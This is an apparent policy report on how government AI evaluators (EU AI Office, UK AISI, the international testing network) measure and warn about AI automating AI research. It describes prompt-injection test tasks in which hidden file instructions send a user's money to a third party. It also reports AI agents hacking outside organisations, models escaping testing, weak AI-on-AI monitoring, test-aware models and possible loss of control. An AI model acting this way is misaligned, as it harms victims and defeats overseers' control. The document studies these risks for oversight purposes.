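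Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that it has given CAISI access to unreleased models without a new law. The government also has leverage over companies even though the system is voluntary. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Forlini. But officials can use that leverage only if they already know that a model is a problem.

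Even a veto over releases would not cover models that a company uses only in-house. To address this, OpenAI's blueprint calls for periodic assessments of powerful models in internal use, in addition to tests before release. Such assessments would come closer to measuring automated AI research than anything CAISI has published, if the assessors could see the company's internal records as well as its models.

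## The European AI Office and other national institutes

The European Commission's AI Office has a legal right to evaluate frontier models, whereas the British and American institutes depend on developers' cooperation. The European rulebook also explicitly mentions AI research automation. But the Office appears to have published no measurements of its own since its powers took effect, and its joint tests with other governments' institutes have covered fraud, data leaks and hacking.

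### How the Code of Practice lists AI research

The rulebook is a code of practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the code, and companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers whose models CAISI evaluated are not listed as signatories.

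In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list 14 abilities that could be sources of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The eleventh is "capabilities to automate AI research and development". The list also includes using tools and handling images, so listing an ability is weak evidence that they were concerned about it.

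The more important list is a shorter one, of four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not one of the four, but it falls under loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code gives a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one possible cause.

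That is enough for the grade *describes it as a risk*, and it is a *conditional warning* because the Code gives no timeline for this. The concern is narrower than the one in AISI's Trends Report, that AI could greatly speed up AI development. If a company's AI systems doubled the pace of its research while people stayed firmly in charge, the Code's definition of loss of control would not obviously apply. But elsewhere in the Code, a risk counts as more serious if it can develop faster than the measures against it.

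### What developers must assess

For each of the four risks, a developer must gather background information, test the model, work out how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions.

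The Code requires developers to make dated forecasts of their models' capabilities, which AISI avoided in its Trends Report. For example, a developer's first tier might be an agent that can do a day's research engineering alone, and its second an agent that can run a month-long project. If its best model has reached only the first tier, the developer must estimate when a later model will go beyond it. The Code justifies looking ahead by the precautionary principle, under which developers identifying risks should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research where the science is incomplete.

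Because developers define the tiers themselves, their forecasts could reveal little about AI research. For example, a developer could base its loss-of-control tiers on the ability to evade human oversight. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects more broadly that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

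Developers must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. Two of the required items relate directly to automated AI research. The developer must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it will develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so, and how later versions may differ. Developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

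A series of these reports could show a company delegating more of its research to AI. But the Code requires only descriptions, so companies need not report figures such as the share of experiments that AI systems design, which Fist and colleagues want them to track. Developers must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The Office's staff could use these to judge what an AI research score meant, which readers of AISI's Trends Report could not do.

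The AI Office should be receiving dated forecasts from most of the leading American developers, but outsiders may never be able to check them. Developers publish summaries of their forecasts and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

It is also unclear how far the law covers models that stay inside a company. The Code calls for lighter tests throughout development but ties the full assessment and the report to a model's release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may still apply to models that a company never releases. In October, the EU was looking into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers models that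 escape from testing. If the act doesn't cover them, the Office could have trouble examining the models that matter most for automating AI research.

### No published measurements since August

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Office appears to have published no measurements of any model's abilities since then.

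The lack of results by early December is weak evidence about what the Office is doing or what it thinks of AI research automation, because four months is a short time for a new regulator. The Office has to choose a model and obtain access before it can start an evaluation, and the Code gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate time for evaluating a model for most systemic risks.

The European AI Office's publications are about who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about outside testers' qualifications and independence. On 27 November 2026, the Office invited experts to another workshop, planned for January 2027, on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. In its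 *Call for participants*, the Commission asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models and deployment logs, whether they should receive advance notice of new training methods, and what they should be free to publish.

Evaluators with that access could find out how much research a company had handed over to AI systems, but the Office was still asking experts how the access should work.

### The international network's joint tests

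The AI Office also belongs to an international network of government institutes, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

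In July 2025, the Network published the results of its third joint exercise, the first to test AI agents. Every member except the US took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. None of the tasks involved machine-learning research.

The full report of the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 distinct tasks on fraud and leaks. Some asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a third party. The rest were vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a batch of tweets that included a password. The institutes ran the tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

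A pass meant the agent had behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents passed about 40% of the time in English. The two models' best results in any language were about 57% and 35%. The highest pass rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were about 99%, although the models and topics were different. The rates partly reflect ability as well as safety, because an agent that couldn't operate its tools also failed on the vague or risky tasks.

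The institutes also tested whether AI models could grade the agents. The two models used as judges disagreed with human graders 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. Similar errors could affect evaluations of research judgment that use AI judges to avoid the expense of human experts.

For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the AI Office ran two open-source models on two public benchmarks. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. The institutes warned that more capable models might behave differently, and AISI later found that they did. Faults in the test computers occurred in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the measured success rates may be too low.

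The exercise tested only a few anonymous models at a single point in time, so its measurements could not show a trend. Its purpose was to improve testing methods, and Seah and colleagues say the models' abilities were not the main focus.

### Guidance that leaves out agents

In July 2026, the Network published its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers existing tests with automatic grading but leaves out tests of agents, studies of how much AI helps people, assessments that require specialist expertise, and the interpretation of results. Seriously measuring AI research automation would probably require all four.

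The Network started with simpler tests because they are likely to be among the first that new evaluators run. The guide also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators toward testing abilities that a machine can easily score, rather than those they want to measure. In AI research, that would favor tests of coding over tests of judgment. Members planned further guidance, particularly on agents.

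### What the other institutes have contributed

The table shows what seven national institutes did in the 2025 exercise and which of them wrote an accompanying article for the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Its source is UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

| Country | Part in the agent exercise | Article in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
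| Singapore | Led the tests on fraud and leaks | How to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models |
| Canada | Translated tasks, graded results, analyzed hacking attempts | What information evaluators should share |
| France | Supplied and translated tasks, ran extra tests | What to prioritize when resources are limited |
| Japan | Checked the English grading, translated tasks, graded results | None listed |
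| South Korea | Checked the English grading, translated tasks, ran extra tests | None listed |
| Australia | Checked the English grading, translated tasks, ran hacking tests | None listed |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated tasks, analyzed hacking attempts | None listed |

None of these contributions is about automating AI research. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* and the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) present the same joint work to domestic readers. India is not a member of the Network. The institutes may have addressed the subject outside their joint work, in other publications or in private advice to ministers.

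### Possible reasons for the silence

The smaller institutes may have concentrated on other subjects because their remits are narrow. The Network's stated aim is to build trust in AI and support its adoption, and testing agents in Kiswahili or Korean serves that aim. Institutes in Kenya and South Korea can also do this testing better than AISI. This explanation fits the AI Office poorly, however, because the Code names the automation of AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

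Money and staff probably matter more. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI. In its article, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. A government with no authority over the leading AI companies might conclude that measuring how well AI systems do AI research would change few of its decisions.

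Limited access to unreleased models could explain a lack of evidence about what happens inside companies. A lack of even basic tests is more likely due to resources and priorities, because an institute can run a public machine-learning benchmark, like the one US AISI used in 2024, on a released model without anyone's permission.

None of these reasons implies that an institute considers the risk small. Some of their governments have expressed alarm about the pace of AI in general. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Canada, Australia and Singapore, joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release. They cited warnings from scientists and executives that progress could outpace the ability to manage its risks, and suggested an international body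 that would convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The UK, the US, France, Japan and India did not sign.

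## The UK technical primer on AI research automation, November 2026

The UK did not join the September call for mandatory testing, but on 30 November 2026 AISI published *Technical primer: how AI is being used to build AI*, an introductory account of why AI development might speed up. The Prime Minister's Office released the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell the same day. A year earlier, AI research had been one unlabeled line on a chart in the Trends Report.

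### What AI does and what people keep

AISI says that agents at AI companies write code, run experiments and repair research infrastructure, and that in some projects AI systems also come up with ideas and test them. People still set priorities and judge results.

This division roughly matches the two main research jobs at AI companies described in CSET's January 2026 workshop report. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which experiments get computing power. By AISI's account, agents can already do much of the engineers' work and have begun to do some of the scientists'.

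That is further than researchers expected in 2024. All the interviewees in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the study AISI had paid for, expected automation over the next five years, until about 2029, to focus on tasks such as coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or analyzing results. The forecast may still hold for most delegated work, since AISI wrote only of "some projects".

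According to CSET, companies use language models at massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and do part of the safety training, all of which once required human judgment. A researcher may still decide which result matters, but AI systems have already made many smaller decisions that led to it.

### The loop, one generation at a time

AISI describes a potential feedback loop, in which better AI systems take on more of the research and their work leads to better systems still. At a single company, it would work like this:

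1. The company finishes a model and gives it to its own researchers, often before the public release.
2. The researchers hand it work that the previous model could not do.
3. They get more done in the same time. At the CSET workshop, an employee of an AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.
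4. The company uses the resulting data, algorithms and faster code to train the next model.
5. The next model can do a larger share of the research, and the cycle repeats.

Companies already do the first four steps to some degree. The dispute is over whether each cycle will speed up research by more than the last one did, or by less.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 20% faster than the one before. The second generation takes 10 months, the third 8.3 and the tenth 2.3. Now suppose the first gain is still 20%, but each later gain is half the previous one. The second generation again takes 10 months and the third takes 9.1, but the tenth takes more than 8. Research never reaches 1.5 times its original speed.

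After three generations, or about two and a half years, the two cases differ by less than a month. An outside observer would struggle to tell them apart at that point, even with accurate dates for every model.

The case that gains would grow rests largely on the number of workers. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of workers. Each better model would enlarge that workforce. GovAI thinks this could compress years of progress into months or less.

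AISI is more reserved. It says the extent and speed of automation are uncertain, and that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

One brake is the work that AI can't do. CSET explains it with Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science about how the slowest parts of a system limit the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

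$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{k}}$$

As *k* grows without limit, *p/k* shrinks to nothing and *S* approaches 1/(1−*p*).

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 50 days of coding and 50 days of choosing experiments, waiting for them and judging the results. If agents do the coding instantly, the project still takes 50 days. Automating half the work therefore at most doubles the pace.

The limit on research speed rises slowly at first and then very fast. It is four times the old pace when AI does 75% of the work, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. So a company could spend years automating most of its research with only a moderate gain in speed, and then gain far more from automating the last few tasks. People who expect slow progress tend to think those last tasks will be hard to automate, while people who expect fast progress think AI will soon be able to do them.

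The share *p* must be a share of working time, so many published figures are hard to use. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. If writing code used to take a third of researchers' time (an invented figure), then *p* is about 27%, and research would speed up by at most 1.4 times even if Claude wrote its share of the code instantly.

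The formula also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. In what CSET calls the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may then move very fast, but people stay central to it.

### Computing power and slow experiments

Limited computing power is another constraint, because a better algorithm usually has to be tested in a training run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about an extreme case in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in mental work. The researchers still thought that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. With the same number of chips, the company would have only 1/900 as much computing power for each hour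 of thinking.

Buying more chips helps with some of this, because a company with enough of them can test ten ideas at once. But experiments that depend on earlier results have to run one after another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an experiment takes three days to design and seven to run. Ten in a row would take 100 days. If design took no time, they would take 70, and extra chips would shorten that only if they made each run faster.

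Agents could weaken this constraint themselves. Making training code more efficient is ordinary work for a research engineer, and it was the task in METR's pilot on the fine-tuning script. If agents halved the seven-day run and designed experiments instantly, ten experiments would take 35 days. Agents might also choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, although models have been weakest at this kind of judgment.

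The best evidence so far is METR's study of Anthropic, which, according to Mowshowitz, found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent research from speeding up further. The study covers one company at one moment, and a bottleneck may appear only once automation has gone further. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated research but says people understand less about how much acceleration would follow, a distinction that fits the evidence well.

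### Two harms, and why they are different

The first harm AISI describes is that automated research could speed up the development of dual-use abilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), such as the skills needed for cyber-attacks or the misuse of biology. These abilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

If a safeguard takes nine months to build and test, and the ability it guards against is a year away, the safeguard will be ready in time. If AI research doubles in pace, the ability arrives after six months, before the safeguard is ready. Agents could speed up work on safeguards too, but the parts that depend on human trials or government decisions won't speed up as much. Testers faced a similar problem when the two Astra models immediately solved the cyber range that AISI had spent five months building.

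In the letter published that day, AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

How soon this harm would reach the outside world depends on how easily an AI system good enough to do AI research could take on other work, and participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about this. Some thought such a system would obviously be good at much else. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in every new field. If the second group is right, large effects outside the companies would lag behind automation inside them, and governments could use the delay to prepare. The delay would probably be short for hacking, which uses many of the same coding skills and needs no laboratory, but it could be much longer for work with pathogens.

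The second harm comes from people losing their part in the process. AISI says that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation shapes the next more, and that in principle a system could do most or all of the work of developing its successor. CSET says human oversight would probably decline as this happens. Researchers already have trouble fully understanding what AI systems produce, and automated research would give them less that they could read and less time to read it, while competition pushed companies to move fast.

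A small fault could then pass from one generation to the next. In the international network's joint exercise, AI judges were too lenient in most languages. If a company used a judge with the same fault for safety training, the training would reward the next model for some unsafe answers. If that model then judged the following generation, the fault could grow without anyone intending it. Several participants in the CSET workshop worried about a worse case, in which a sophisticated AI system with unwanted goals uses the research process to pursue them. CSET describes this as more speculative.

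Either harm could occur without the other. A company could double its pace while people check every important step, or hand over its research to AI systems and go no faster. The Trends Report had mentioned only the speed of development, and the European Code of Practice deals with automated AI research mainly as a possible cause of lost control. AISI's primer covers both harms and is the fullest account of the risk that any government testing body has published. It rates *describes it as a risk* on the scale of concern. Its warnings are conditional on automation going further than it has.

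### Safeguards before release

Both harms can begin while a model is still inside the company, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent them. AISI made a similar point in October, writing that risks were now emerging during development and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. In September, the prime minister promised to work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

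AISI's primer also addresses what developers could do, and proposals made earlier in the year show the range of options. CSET wants companies to manage the risks of models they use internally for research, and notes that several already treat skill at AI research as a trigger for stronger safety and security measures. GovAI goes further and asks policymakers to develop ways to constrain an acceleration. These include:

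- concrete safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues development
- monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with a way to shut them down
- research on isolated networks
- a speed limit on the growth of capabilities.

Monitoring and isolation would mainly help people stay in control and would do little to slow down a company that complied. A speed limit would give testers time, but a company that followed it would lose its lead if rivals didn't. GovAI therefore proposes preparing verifiable international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. IFP is warier of such limits. It argues that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies, and that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It still supports some preparation now, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned laws.

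### Why more data might not settle the dispute

AISI wants better evidence for governments and the public, but that evidence may not lead experts to agree. At the July 2025 CSET workshop, which included participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, those with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress toward systems far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still less capable than people in at least some important areas.

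Skeptics and people who expected fast progress could each explain away the other's evidence. Models were then bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that models would improve quickly once the tools did. Similarly, people who expected fast progress could see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an acceleration, while skeptics could see only that companies automate tasks that are simple to describe and check first, and will soon run out of them.

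The participants differed widely on how likely an explosive acceleration was, but they agreed that it was possible and justified preparation. They also thought it could happen in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. A government that waits for experts to agree on how likely it is may therefore find out too late.

The most promising way to narrow the dispute is to watch which kinds of task AI takes over. CSET arranges benchmarks for AI research into four levels: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the last two. If models moved from experiments to ideas as fast as they had moved from engineering to experiments, it would be much harder to argue that they were only doing the easy tasks. If they stayed at experiments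 for years while their coding scores kept rising, the skeptics would have a good case.

### What a state tester could find out alone

The workshop's participants also listed signs of automation to watch for. The table's first column gives these signs, taken from CSET. The second is a judgment, based on what testing bodies have managed so far, of what a body such as AISI could gather without a company's help.

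| Indicator | Could a state tester gather it alone? |
|---|---|
| Length of task a model can complete | Yes, for released models |
| Success at "messy" tasks with vague goals | Yes, but people would have to grade much of the work |
| Ability to learn new facts and skills while working | Partly, because good measures don't exist yet |
| Benchmarks for engineering and experiments | Yes, for released models |
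| Benchmarks for ideas and strategy | Only in simplified form, because realistic ones need a company's code and records of past experiments |
| Division of research spending between staff, AI and computing power | No |
| Hiring of researchers and engineers | Partly, from job advertisements |
| New kinds of work that researchers have to take on | Partly, from interviews |
| Size of delegated tasks, and how often people step in | No |
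| Gap between internal and released models | No |
| Pace at which training methods improve | Only roughly, from published research |
| Researchers' own impressions | Partly, from interviews |

A tester working alone can therefore learn a lot about what released models can do, but little about what companies do with their newest ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies.

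CSET expects benchmark results to give early warning, because a model has to be capable of a task before a company can delegate it. Company records come later, but they show what has happened. AISI is therefore better placed to say that automation has become possible than that it has taken place.

Workshop participants rated three indicators as both valuable and feasible to collect now: task length, the pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions. METR already publishes data on task length. One way to measure the pace of research is to track how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance in training. If a new method needs half as much, the company has in effect doubled its computing power. Some companies have begun to measure this, but an outsider would need their training records to check the results. Researchers' impressions are easier to obtain, as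 the Epoch AI and Forethought interviews show, though employees may not be free to discuss unreleased models.

For other information, governments depend on what companies choose to share. CSET calls these disclosures patchy and notes that a company may select what it releases to support a story that attracts investors. GovAI proposes requiring companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions. It also suggests placing auditors inside the companies.

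However, some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and CSET warns that strict legal rules could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. It suggests giving governments the sensitive details in private and the public a more general account.

Giving an outside evaluator access to a company's internal evidence doesn't by itself give the public much to check. Anthropic commissioned METR to study its research and let METR see internal evidence, but Salvaggio reports that the company redacted the most useful part from the published version, saying it might help competitors develop similar techniques.

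## The UK institute's letter to the prime minister, November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office released the full text that afternoon. The letter came out alongside AISI's primer and was shorter and more urgent. It was the strongest public statement a government testing body had made on the subject.

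### The steps of the argument

The argument starts with what AI companies are already doing and ends with what could go wrong.

| Claim | Main support | Does it rest on AISI's own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities are advancing rapidly | Growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete | Yes |
| Companies use AI to build their next models, and this is speeding up development | Company figures and an estimate by METR | No |
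| Recursive self-improvement has come much closer | Inference from companies' growing use of AI | No |
| Current safety techniques have significant limitations | Tests of a recent OpenAI model, and incidents at AI companies | Partly |
| No reliable evidence shows that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | The lack of such evidence | Only indirectly |
| Capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | All of the claims above | No |

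AISI's best-supported claim is that capabilities are advancing rapidly, because it measured part of that advance itself. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to under five. The directors added that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster. That goes further than AISI did in May, when it declined to say whether growth had sped up again. But these measurements are of hacking, and AISI has published no growth rate for AI research, the letter's main subject.

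Few people dispute that companies use AI in their research, but AISI's tests of finished models can't show whether this speeds up development. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that goes through the letter's evidence, the directors relied on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic and on METR's estimate that models are improving about twice as fast as before. The reliability of the claim that AI speeds up development therefore depends on the information the companies chose to share.

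The Straits Times quotes the directors as writing that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". This claim is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure progress toward it. If agents went from doing a tenth of a company's research to doing half of it, the company would be much closer to full automation, but the remaining half might consist of the judgments that models handle worst. In a transcript posted in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham reads out the directors' caveat that it is "highly uncertain" how far the trend will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no people involved.

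The directors were blunter about safety, telling Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). This standard is demanding, because a technique that makes a model behave well 999 times in 1,000 would not meet it. It is also reasonable for a company that runs agents on a large scale, since one failure in 1,000 means ten failures a day if the agents do 10,000 tasks daily.

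Some of the evidence for this claim comes from AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which found weaknesses in using one AI model to monitor another and in testing models that suspect they are being tested. The rest comes from incidents, such as one in July when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Such evidence is more persuasive than a laboratory result because it comes from current systems in real use.

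The Straits Times and Faisal quote different versions of the claim about future systems. In the newspaper's version, no reliable evidence shows that current techniques will be "adequate" for "substantially more capable systems". In Faisal's, no reliable evidence suggests that they can "ensure the safety" of "more capable systems". Faisal's version is easier to defend, because hardly any technique could ensure safety, but the newspaper's is more useful to a prime minister, who needs to know whether the safeguards will be good enough.

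Neither version means that the techniques will fail. Some lack of evidence is unavoidable, because nobody can test a safeguard on a model that doesn't exist yet. Still, if safeguards had held up through several generations of models, that would be some evidence that they would hold up in the next. AISI has tested frontier models for three years and would probably know if developers had safeguards with that record, although its access depends on their cooperation.

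In a sentence Faisal quotes, the directors then wrote that AI systems could take over more and more of the development work and speed it up, just as people's "ability to monitor those systems weakens". This claim is stronger than the argument needs, because oversight can fall behind even while it improves. As an invented example, if agents' work doubles every six months and people's capacity to check it doubles every year, people who can check everything today will be able to check half of it in a year. In three years they will be able to check an eighth, even though their capacity will have grown eightfold.

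The main gap in the argument is that AI could also improve oversight. Agents that write training code can write monitoring tools too, and a company could put most of its extra research capacity into safety. The directors' conclusion holds only if automation improves capabilities more than it improves oversight. That seems likely while companies compete to release better models, but the cyber measurements and the company figures don't establish it.

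### "Highly uncertain"

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the letter's central sentence in full. In it, the institute says it believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that "on the current course" AI could outpace people's means of supervising and controlling it, with "potentially significant consequences for harm".

The sentence's "could" already makes it a claim about what is possible, so it is odd for the directors to be highly uncertain about it as well. They may mean that they can't rule the outcome out and have no idea how likely it is, which someone who put the chance at one in ten could agree with. Or they may mean that it will probably happen but they wouldn't be surprised to be wrong, which would fit a chance of two in three. "We believe" suggests the second reading, since people don't usually say they believe something they consider a remote possibility.

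The directors limit their claim to "the current course", so they won't have been wrong if companies slow down or safety research improves and capabilities never exceed people's ability to control them. The phrase also suggests that somebody could change the course, which may be why they wrote to a prime minister.

The directors said they were highly uncertain about how far automation will go and whether it will lead to a loss of control. They stated the limits of today's safety techniques without hedging. A journalist can fairly report those limits as AISI's unqualified judgment, but not the warning about losing control.

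De Zoete and Burnikell did not give a date or probability for either warning. They came closest to a timetable near the end, where they wrote that "AI progress could now move extremely quickly". They added that there might be no clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of a company approaching recursive self-improvement, until it was under way.

This is a good reason to prepare early, as participants in CSET's workshop had also agreed. According to ai-monitor, the letter explains that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any state testers or the public get access, and never release some of them.

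But the same point makes the warning hard to test. An uneventful 2027 could mean that automation had stalled or that it was speeding up unseen. Evidence from inside companies could help distinguish these possibilities. If METR's study were repeated and found less acceleration, that would be evidence against the warning, as would safeguards that worked equally well on several successive generations of models.

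### How far AISI had moved since December 2025

AISI wrote in its earlier Trends Report that its findings were not a forecast and that general intelligence might plausibly arrive "in the coming years". The letter is no less cautious on the scale used so far, since both documents contain a *conditional warning* and neither contains a *dated forecast*.

AISI moved much further up the scale of concern. In December 2025, its treatment of automated AI research rated only *on a test list*. Less than a year later, its directors wrote to the prime minister about the subject and described the current course as potentially harmful, which puts AISI at the highest grade, *puts the matter to national leaders*. The wording also changed from what was "plausible" to what the directors believed, and from the coming years to "now".

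The letter's language about harm, however, was milder than some that AISI had used before. According to Westminster Brief's record of a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer quoted AISI's earlier warning of a worst case, "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". In the letter's central sentence, AISI called the harm only "potentially significant". It had described the earlier, worse outcome as a remote possibility, but it now wrote that a vaguer harm could follow from what companies were already doing.

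The change probably came more from events inside AI companies than from AISI's own tests. By November 2026, AISI could draw on company figures, METR's study and real incidents, which cover some of what tests miss.

### How the prime minister restated it

Shortly before Burnham became prime minister in July, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham and asked whether that could last. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, that he wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI".

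Burnham was answering Byrne, who had asked about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI without people in the loop. He read out two passages from the letter, including the words "highly uncertain" both times. According to The Straits Times, he also said the picture was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

Burnham's own summary was less careful. He said that as AI "advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control", the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The directors had left open whether AI could build better AI by itself, but he spoke as if it were already on its way there. He also replaced their "human involvement" with "human control", which is different because a company could take people out of its research and still be able to shut it down, or keep plenty of people involved and lose track of what its agents were doing.

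The official summary, a press release from the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), omits the hedge. It is still cautious in places, describing a moment that "we could be approaching". But it also describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which is an exaggeration, since some participants in CSET's workshop had expected very rapid progress.

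### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would rest on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
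- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Openness and independent checks are the most relevant to the letter, because they could produce evidence of an acceleration before its effects reached the public. Their usefulness would depend on whether they covered models that a company uses only internally. The guardrail on misuse has little to do with automated research.

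None of the four limits how much research a company may hand over to AI. Burnham asked countries to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control, but he didn't say where the line was. If agents choose and run all the experiments and a manager approves a one-page summary each week, people would disagree about whether that counts as human control. A compact would have to settle such cases before anyone could check whether a company was complying.

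G20 leaders will not meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. At AISI's last published rate, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would grow about sixfold between the letter and the summit.

As a first step, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In October, AISI described its work with developers as best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Two months later, the prime minister wanted governments to discuss standards.

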